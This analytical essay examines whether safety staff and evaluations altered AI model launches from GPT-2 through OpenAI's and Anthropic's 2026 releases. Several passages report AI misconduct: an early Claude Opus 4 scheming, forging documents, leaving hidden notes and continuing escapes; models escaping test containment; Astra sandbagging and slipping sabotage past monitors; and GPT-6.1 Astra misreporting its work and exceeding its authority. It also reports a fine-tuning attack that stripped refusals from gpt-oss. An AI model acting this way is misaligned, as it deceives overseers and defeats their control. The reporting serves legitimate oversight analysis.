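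OpenAI probably believed in the risk and enjoyed the attention as well. Wanting coverage does not prove that its concern was false. It said it hoped to start a debate about when researchers should withhold their work, which required public attention. Nearly a year earlier, it had written in its charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. It also worked with outside institutions for nine months, which was more than it needed to do for publicity.

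The more useful criticism was that withholding the model would not work. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that it would hurt students and researchers with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild GPT-2 from the published paper. Five or more groups did rebuild it, which suggests she was right about how easy this was, at least for people with money and expertise. Amanda Askell and Brundage replied for OpenAI that they were being cautious because they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

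Reactions differed by profession. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision as a first attempt to set norms for publishing risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky.

### What the wait changed in GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. The company has said in one account that its safety work before the launch took six months, and in another that it took eight.

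OpenAI's GPT-4 system card shows that the model changed in that time. More than 50 outside experts tested early versions, and the card shows an early version's answers beside those of the launched version. When asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, the early version listed methods and the launched version refused. OpenAI collected extra training data so that GPT-4 would refuse to help make dangerous chemicals, one of the problems its testers had raised. It also used a separate model to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content.

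These changes match what the testers found, which is good evidence that the testing influenced the product. It is less clear that the testing delayed it, because OpenAI had announced no earlier date and a company would spend some months turning a newly trained model into a product even without safety testing. GPT-4 could have been one of the unnamed models that Murati reportedly postponed for safety teams, but no source says so.

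According to Windows Central, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that it uncovered dangerous capabilities only two months in. The published account does not specify those capabilities. This person was complaining that OpenAI had cut the testing of later models to days, so they had a reason to stress what a long test could find. If the account is accurate, a one-week test like GPT-4o's would have missed the capabilities found in GPT-4.

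OpenAI also asked forecasters how the timing of the launch might affect competition between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk of a race in which developers lowered their safety standards. OpenAI published this prediction in the system card but launched GPT-4 without the extra wait.

Some members of the public used GPT-4 before its official launch, first through Microsoft's unapproved test in India and then through the new Bing. At least some of them used it before the safety work was complete.

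### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

The claim that Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022 comes from Anthropic. In an essay on AI safety published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company said it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and other publicly available models had narrowed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has since given journalists much the same account.

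Part of this account has independent support. In April 2022, Anthropic researchers published a paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, which described models of up to 52 billion parameters that people could chat with. Anthropic therefore had a working chatbot about seven months before ChatGPT came out. But the paper does not show that the company was ready to launch one, or that it considered launching and decided against it. An email or board minutes from the summer of 2022 would be much better evidence than an essay written after ChatGPT's success, when Anthropic had to explain why it was late.

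Anthropic, then a young company with few employees and no consumer product, might also have waited for reasons unrelated to safety. It tried Claude with selected partners, then opened it to customers on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4.

The stated reason for delaying Claude was that releasing it could speed up the race to build more capable AI. That concern had little to do with how Claude behaved, so filters or extra training could not fix it. It could fade only as other companies released comparable models, which they did. It is also hard to separate safety staff from management here. Several of Anthropic's founders, including Amodei, had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and if the account is true, the company's leaders were themselves worried about safety.

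### Two delays for OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI planned to release an open-weight language model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in the summer of 2025. It would be the company's first since GPT-2, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). In June Altman postponed the release without mentioning safety, saying that his researchers had done something unexpected and needed a bit longer.

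He postponed it again on 11 July, a week before the planned launch. This time he said OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", Gizmodo (2025) reported. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, made the same point, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI had been able to roll back GPT-4o that April because it ran on the company's own servers, but it could not delete an open-weight model from other people's computers. The model, gpt-oss, came out on 5 August, about three weeks late.

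OpenAI had good reason to test this model differently, because attackers can train an open-weight model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. A test of the released version therefore reveals little about what they could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to simulate an attacker with expert knowledge, strong training software and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

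They first rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3, an OpenAI model rated below "High" risk, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. Training on hacking barely helped, and none of the models could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

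OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed these tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity. A "High" rating would have been a serious obstacle to release, because attackers could have trained away the refusals that gpt-oss relied on as a safeguard.

Some of this testing took place before the July delay. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates biological risks, finished its own tests of the altered model before the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2 on 11 July, the day Altman announced the delay. OpenAI then compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and another new Chinese model, Qwen 3 Thinking, and found that both were competitive with its altered model on the biology tests. The delay strengthened OpenAI's case that the release was safe, partly because competitors had time to catch up and gpt-oss would therefore add less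 to what people could already download.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that this kind of comparison has a weakness, because a series of open releases could each add very little and together still bring dangerous capabilities within everyone's reach. GPT-2's staged release raised the same problem within one company.

No source names anyone on the safety staff who asked for the July delay. Gizmodo also reported unconfirmed alternative explanations, including that Kimi K2 had prompted the delay or that OpenAI had found a problem late. OpenAI has not publicly said that it changed the weights after 11 July. The tests used a nearly finished version that OpenAI described as similar in capability to the released one.

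### Which of the reviewers' advice did OpenAI take?

OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the way it had simulated an attacker. These reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

The reviewers got OpenAI to test more thoroughly for biological risk. It added training examples about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and created a new test from procedures that scientists had used but that were not available online. It also replaced an outdated virology test and reported refusals separately from other failures. For hacking, it tried having the model propose several next steps and choose the best one, but rejected a recommendation to do this in every test because it expected little benefit. It also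 refused to drop ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory troubleshooting, from its criteria for "High" risk. Keeping it was probably the more cautious choice, because OpenAI thought the test measured something the others missed.

METR, which had made 17 of the recommendations, published its own account that October (METR, 2025). It counted 8 of them as implemented. It considered an urgent one, which asked OpenAI to explain what results would make a model "High" risk, partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it made a holistic judgement. It later said that it had registered internal thresholds in advance, but it did not show them to METR. Without seeing those thresholds, an outsider cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to failing.

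OpenAI had also kept the review narrow. Recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk, use data OpenAI could obtain, and take no more than 14 business days to carry out. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so it had no occasion to object to the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of the paper, though METR said its conclusions had not changed.

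All the adopted recommendations concerned the tests or how OpenAI reported them. The recommendations could have stopped the launch if the tests had found a dangerous ability, but they did not change the model that people downloaded.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research made a much more direct recommendation to Anthropic, which had hired it to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version "either internally or externally", even though it did not think the model was capable of causing a catastrophe. Apollo found that the model schemed more than any other leading model it had studied, and sometimes kept up its deception when questioned. The model tried to write self-spreading computer worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself, although Apollo thought these efforts would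 probably have failed in practice.

Anthropic made the advice public in the model's safety report, the *System Card* (2025). Fortune (2025) and other outlets reported it after the launch on 22 May. Apollo had objected to an earlier version of the model, though a headline alone might suggest that Anthropic released it against its evaluator's advice.

Anthropic said the behaviour came largely from the early version being far too willing to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic reduced this flaw after Apollo's tests, and said that the final model behaved roughly like other released models in similar situations.

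The developer's staff had seen largely the same problems, so they might have fixed the flaw without Apollo. The system card does not record when either group reported its findings or whether the launch date moved. Apollo's advice may have made the repair more urgent, but there is no evidence of how much.

Anthropic also had no results from Apollo's tests on the finished model. It based its claim of improvement on its own automated audits, which covered similar scenarios. Rerunning Apollo's tests would have shown directly how much scheming remained. It is hard to see why Anthropic did not arrange this for behaviour it had called "highly concerning".

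If the model was led to believe that it had already escaped from Anthropic's servers, it would usually continue the escape. Anthropic also trained against this behaviour, but too near the end to do much good, and acknowledged that it was "still largely present in the final model". The company released the model anyway because it trusted its own security and had found that the model seldom tried to escape on its own.

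Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stronger set of protections than any of its earlier models had. These dealt mainly with biological weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make them. The protections were a substantial change, but they were unrelated to the scheming that Apollo had objected to.

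## Who or what slowed the frontier releases of 2026?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during testing. This is the clearest case that year of safety staff changing a launch, although nobody has reported that executives wanted to release the model against the researchers' advice. The other slowdowns at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly resulted from models' hacking abilities, security incidents or government concern, and some stopped training rather than a launch.

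| When | Decision | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| By June | Anthropic restricted Mythos, then released a safer version | The model's hacking ability |
| June | OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 | US government concern about hacking |
| August | OpenAI paused some training and slowed work on Astra | A security incident, then test results that brought a written rule into force |
| September | OpenAI launched Astra without general access to its most advanced hacking features | The same test results and rule |
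| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | A second security incident |
| 28 September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests |

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had tied levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. If the company could not get the safeguards ready in time, the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The commitment covered deployment as well as development, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. An employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could therefore cite a rule that required the company to stop.

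Anthropic dropped this commitment in the version it published on 24 February 2026. It explained that it did so partly because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure, but it thought ambiguous evidence would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

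Anthropic had also hoped that governments would step in by the time models became this capable, but governments had moved slowly. Some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The new policy also includes the argument that a pause by one developer while less careful ones carried on "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. That may well be true of a long pause by a single company. But a company that accepts the argument will nearly always have a reason to continue, because some competitor will be less careful. The policy partly addresses this by requiring extra approval for risk reports that rely heavily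 on the argument.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two sets of precautions: those it would take regardless of what other companies did, and those it recommended to the whole industry. It now publishes safety goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who followed the policy closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from AI companies were worthless. Anthropic said the old policy had led it to build better filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons, but it did not cite any launch that the policy had delayed. Staff are therefore not known to have used the rule that the revision removed, though they might have needed it later.

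### Mythos and GPT-5.6

Anthropic at first restricted access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities, then released a safer version in June. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research, told Axios at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative". Releasing a safer version is what one would expect if hacking ability was the reason for the restriction. The outcome counts as narrowed if Anthropic had originally meant to release the full model to everyone. It is unclear from Penn's remark who recommended the restriction, but she works on the product side, so managers there at least defended the caution in public.

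The government was more directly involved in the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI postponed the model in June after US officials became concerned about cyber risk, and released it in July. In August, the Trump administration was still developing its process for evaluating models before release, so its influence in June was probably informal.

When GPT-5.6 came out, the OpenAI researcher Micah Carroll publicly described misaligned behaviour in it, meaning that it acted against people's intentions. This description does not show whether Carroll opposed the release or whether anyone had advised OpenAI to wait. The postponement was over hacking, so it is not evidence that OpenAI held the model back to correct its behaviour.

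### Why OpenAI slowed work on Astra

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Astra, the company's next major model, was not among them. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research settings where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Early in August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

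Later that week OpenAI announced a second reason to slow down. Its tests had shown a large improvement in Astra's hacking ability over a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, explains that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

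- it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help;
- it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High". At "Critical", it requires safeguards during development as well as before deployment, whether or not it plans to release the model. So OpenAI had a written reason to slow work on Astra before anyone decided on a launch, and it paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

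On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved. Much of the other work on Astra also remained paused, and the company admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the monitored work.

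The order of events helps separate the causes. Dalton's remarks came before the "Critical" announcement, so the July incident had already slowed research by then. The test results then triggered the rule about safeguards during development and put Astra's launch in doubt.

Safety staff very probably contributed to those results, because testing models for dangerous abilities was their job. OpenAI based its conclusion on its own evaluations and on "expert assessments", but did not identify the experts. Neither post mentioned objections from staff or disagreement with executives. Dalton, the only employee quoted on the slowdown, was explaining company policy rather than opposing it.

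The government does not appear to have asked for this delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first model to meet the "Critical" threshold. It said it would release the model soon but limit its most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". Demand was so high that OpenAI soon paused new subscriptions to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

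Several safeguards match the danger OpenAI had announced in August. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to get around its refusals, and to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company had flagged as possibly high-risk. It also began to monitor Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers had the model use tools. These changes are good evidence that the evaluations altered the product, because ordinary launch problems, such as a shortage of servers, would not have produced them.

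They probably delayed it too, but by how much is unclear. OpenAI had not announced a launch date before August, and Astra came out less than four weeks after the first warning. The White House official referred to plans "to delay the release", so some earlier schedule must have existed. If the two-week training pause covered Astra, as seems likely, the model was perhaps a few weeks late. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. OpenAI may have felt some pressure not to wait longer, though there is no direct evidence that this affected the date.

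It is also unclear how much the wait improved Astra's alignment, which is how reliably a model does what people intend. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". In September the company reported that Astra respected security boundaries and the limits of its tasks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour about half as often as Sol. But the company compared the finished model with Sol, not with Astra as it was when the slowdown began.

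One worse result was that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling this reasoning and less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them. OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. That is a fair defence of the launch, but good alignment results are harder to trust when the model is better at hiding its intentions.

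### Why Anthropic did not pause

Four days before OpenAI's 18 August announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report on its safeguards. It said that the safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, and that if its staff followed them, it would not have to pause work on its most capable models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two in public.

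The argument is sound if the safeguards work, because a pause is only useful if there is something to fix. But Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. Axios did not count this as an escape, and correcting such a mistake may not require stopping all training. Still, it was a failure of the containment that the company was asking outsiders to trust.

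Anthropic's position was also consistent with its February revision. It had called in June for a global pause in AI development, so it was willing to consider stopping if others did too, but it rejected the idea of stopping alone. OpenAI did stop some of its work alone in August, though only for weeks.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, thought the company's pause was a positive sign and a possible guide for handling future safety concerns. Her approval is somewhat more credible because she had voted to fire Altman in 2023 and had no obvious reason to flatter his company. In her view, slowing down means that AI companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and it need not involve a fixed waiting period. By her standard, the three and a half weeks between the "Critical" warning and the decision to release Astra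 were enough only if OpenAI had met its requirements by then. The public has mainly the company's own assessment of whether it had.

### The September training pause

A second incident stopped OpenAI's training a month later. On 20 September an internal research model got around the restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

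OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume once it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had tested them with its own attacks. It abandoned training of the model involved and planned to start a new run with better alignment. According to OpenAI, the pause lasted until 1 October.

The cause of this pause is well established because OpenAI linked it to the incident in a published report. Safety staff may have recommended the pause, but the published explanation does not depend on anyone's advice. The pause did not directly stop a launch. The model that escaped was a research model, and there is no public plan to release it.

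In November, after the failure, OpenAI said its frontier training now ran without live internet access. If its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, they stop the work automatically, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report). Offline training addresses the model's contact with the chatbot, and the faster halt addresses the two and a half hours when nobody stopped it.

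### The launch OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. The model was the next version of the one OpenAI had launched at the start of September, and it wrote better and could complete more difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was abandoning the release because of safety concerns "that researchers raised during internal testing" (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

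Saachi Jain, who led safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority more often. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It would continue with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. For example, such a model might send private files to an outside service while fixing a failing program, then omit this from its report to the user.

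The two faults came with an improvement, as engineers had made the model less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. Jain described a trade-off between a model that stays within its authority and one that is too lazy to finish the job, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's report. She said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar".

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had delayed the launch (Beaumont (2026), *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), while the Journal wrote that OpenAI was scrapping it. The Journal's word is probably more accurate, because OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*) and said it would work on the safety of more capable future models instead.

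The case comes closer than any other in 2026 to meeting the four conditions for saying that a concern changed a launch. Researchers raised concerns during testing, before the decision. The head of safety systems knew about them and cited the same faults as the reason for the decision. OpenAI also had a plan with an approximate date, and abandoned it.

Other explanations are possible but weaker. OpenAI was short of computing power that month, but a company in that position would be more likely to limit access to a model than cancel it. The training pause may have made the faults harder to repair quickly, which could explain why OpenAI cancelled the model instead of delaying it a few weeks. But the pause would not have made a model that had already passed its tests unsafe to release.

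Publicity is the most serious alternative explanation. OpenAI confirmed its decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while its agents' unauthorised activities were in the news and Altman was calling for the industry to slow down. Withholding a model made the company look responsible. But it also left OpenAI without that model to launch at its annual developer conference the next day, and the company had used earlier conferences to launch new models. Jain also gave a specific and embarrassing reason, that the model "was more deceptive than the last version", and a company that only wanted praise could have said less.

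The researchers may have told managers that OpenAI should not release the model, which would be a release objection, or they may have reported bad test results and left the decision to others. The phrase "concerns raised by researchers" could describe either. Neither the Journal nor the Associated Press named the researchers or reported that an executive had argued for the launch.

At OpenAI, safety staff ran or supervised tests, the results were bad, and the company acted on them. When Google released Bard, by contrast, two reviewers recommended blocking the product and their director allegedly removed the recommendation. OpenAI's review worked as reviews are supposed to, and safety staff may have most of their influence this way. But the case does not show what OpenAI would have done if its executives had badly wanted the launch and the safety staff had still said no.

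OpenAI also seems to have become stricter over the summer. In July it released GPT-5.6 despite acknowledging worrying misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for getting worse in a similar way. Astra's faults may have been more serious, and OpenAI has not published results that would allow a direct comparison. But in August it announced that it would require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and the incidents of July and September gave its managers good reason to take bad results seriously.

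Outside academics mostly welcomed the decision but asked for more evidence. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, said outsiders needed a way to find out how OpenAI had made the decision, and that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. He added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

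### Reviews before release

On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI also published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough. Engineers use them in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

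By November, OpenAI required a review each time a model moved from research to employee use, and another when it moved from employee use to public release. Four outside organisations had also begun assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Reviews at these points could give safety staff an earlier say. Safety cases would also shift the burden of proof from testers, who ordinarily have to show that something is wrong, to the people who want to proceed, who would have to show that the model is safe enough. An unexplained doubt, like the one about GPT-4o's flattery, would then count against proceeding. This works only if reviewers can reject a weak argument, and OpenAI's account does not yet include a public example of a launch that failed such a review.

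### Did OpenAI slow down to keep its researchers?

Staff can also influence a company without objecting to anything in particular, because executives know that unhappy researchers may leave. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort not to release misaligned models. Several safety leaders had left the company that summer, and he argued that even more researchers would have left without a pause.

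The theory is plausible because OpenAI's researchers could easily find work elsewhere, and replacing them would be slow and expensive. If it is correct, the people who left had some influence, though over the general pace of work and not over a product they had objected to. But Freedman was speaking from outside the company, and he cited no threat to resign and no conversation in which executives worried about one. The security incident and Astra's test results were enough by themselves to explain the pause.

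A similar claim about September is even harder to assess. At a company meeting that month, Altman discussed asking rivals to join a voluntary pause. According to Siddiqui, this followed resignations, warnings by former researchers that had spread widely online, and new disclosures about agents escaping their test environments. Any of these may have influenced him. But OpenAI had already slowed its training in August, before Jacob Coxon resigned.

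Some of the caution came from OpenAI's leadership. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote that the rapid progress of machine intelligence called for "extreme caution", and OpenAI then quoted the phrase in its policy proposals. When senior leaders already want to slow down, a worried researcher has much less need to object, and outsiders can't easily tell who persuaded whom. Freedman expected the length of any slowdown to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify alignment internally. Safety staff can help with verification but have little control over the market.

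## How representative are the cases that became public?

Counting the successes and failures among the public cases would give a poor estimate of how often safety staff change a launch, because whether a case becomes public depends partly on how it ended (a selection effect). A reviewer whom executives overruled has a grievance, and so has more reason to call a reporter than one who persuaded a manager to postpone a feature and probably still works at the company. Companies also like to announce delays that make them look responsible.

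If Meta's spokesman was right, testers' findings stopped the company from releasing a chatbot, but outsiders learned of this only because New Mexico had sued Meta. Mira Murati's sworn account of sending GPT-4 Turbo to the safety board also became public because of a lawsuit. Other cases like these probably remain unknown because no lawyer has had a reason to look for them.

### An illustration with invented numbers

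Suppose that safety staff raise 100 objections to releases over several years, and 80 of them change the launch. Suppose 2 percent of the successful objections become public, compared with 30 percent of the unsuccessful ones. On average, outsiders will hear of 1.6 successes and 6 failures. They will conclude that safety staff succeed 21 percent of the time, when the true rate is 80 percent.

If successes were publicized more often than failures, the bias would run in the opposite direction. The table shows the results with the two publicity rates swapped, first with the same true success rate and then with a much lower one.

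| Who supplies the news (invented numbers) | True success rate | Successes made public | Failures made public | Success rate outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly overruled staff | 80% | 1.6 (2% of 80) | 6 (30% of 20) | 21% |
| Mostly companies | 80% | 24 (30% of 80) | 0.4 (2% of 20) | 98% |
| Mostly companies | 20% | 6 (30% of 20) | 1.6 (2% of 80) | 79% |

The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In all three rows, the odds that outsiders see equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the publicity rate for successes to the publicity rate for failures. In the first row, the true odds are 4 and the ratio is 2/30, so outsiders see odds of about 0.27, or a success rate of 21 percent.

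The formula can also be used to calculate the true success rate from the public one. Suppose 21 percent of the public cases are successes. The true rate is 80 percent if failures are 15 times as likely as successes to become public, 21 percent if both are equally likely, and less than 2 percent if successes are 15 times as likely. Nobody knows how likely failures are to become public relative to successes. Finding more cases through the same newspapers, lawsuits and company posts would not help, because the new cases would have the same bias.

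The ratio has probably changed over time. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements kept many former employees quiet. By contrast, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) alone drew on more than two dozen sources. A rise in public warnings since 2023 could therefore mean that staff object more often, or only that they talk to reporters more often. Mills's sources were worried about unreleased models, so it is too early to count their warnings as successes or failures.

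### Three readings of the evidence

Many former employees think commercial pressure usually outweighs safety concerns. Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" and David Robinson's about sprinting between launches both express this view. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch works with AI whistleblowers, so he is more likely to meet people whose companies ignored them than people whose companies listened. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, had already reported on a study commissioned by the US government, whose co-author said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate".

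People who hold this view can treat Bard and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o as typical, and the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as an exception that OpenAI could accept because it already had a strong model on sale. Their claim is about what usually happens, so a single case like GPT-6.1 Astra does not refute it. The best evidence against it would be internal files showing that executives regularly gave up launch dates they cared about because safety staff had objected, especially when a competitor was about to release something.

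A more favourable view is that safety staff do influence launches, but mostly without the public hearing of it. Meta's spokesman was describing this when he said the company tests products to find such problems. On this view, a successful review leads to a new filter or a later launch date. A source gave this view some support by telling Fortune that Murati had sometimes delayed models for safety teams.

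A lack of public successes doesn't show that safety staff influence launches quietly, because there would also be none if staff never succeeded. Evidence of quiet influence could include a release plan that changed in the week after a reviewer's memo. Review files would be evidence against it if most recommendations changed nothing or, as allegedly happened to Google's reviewers with Bard, never reached the people deciding.

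Other critics believe that announced caution is partly marketing, as some machine-learning researchers said of GPT-2 in 2019. In October 2026, Dario Amodei answered a broader criticism of Anthropic by listing safety measures, including the delay of Mythos, that he said had been "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each measure. Mowshowitz did not think any of the measures were "nefarious schemes", but he thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to take several of them.

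The cost of a delay is good evidence that a company is sincere about safety, but not proof, because a company can lose sales this quarter and gain the trust of customers and investors for years. Anthropic, for example, was about to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote. Unannounced delays would be stronger evidence against the marketing theory, because they win no praise. Meta said nothing publicly about its chatbot for about eight months. An internal estimate from before an announcement would also be strong evidence if it showed that managers expected to lose far more than they could gain.

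These views can all be right about different decisions. The same company might readily add a filter a tester asks for, refuse to move a launch date, and later advertise a delay it could not have avoided.

### Fear, confidentiality and hindsight

Employees have good reason to fear the consequences of speaking up. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, took a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases. The cases ranged from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 43 to 57 percent damaged their careers. (The figures are ranges because some cases lacked information.)

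Half of these people first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80 percent made their last report to an outsider. We would expect this pattern if people go public mainly after internal reports fail. An employee whose first internal report solves the problem will never appear on a list of famous whistleblowers. Beri and Baker acknowledged that their sample had this bias, since it included only people whose reports eventually succeeded. They also thought that famous cases were less likely to involve anonymous sources.

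There is little direct evidence about AI employees. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a study in which 82 percent of AI workers stayed quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. "AI workers" can include people who have never worked on a frontier model, so the rate at OpenAI or Anthropic could be different.

In a more relevant survey, AIWI, a nonprofit that promotes protections for AI employees, is asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops them from raising concerns. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey, which is anonymous and does not require people to name their employer. AIWI has promised a report but has not yet published results. This survey will also have a selection effect, because people with a grievance have more reason to answer and the most frightened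 may not trust any survey.

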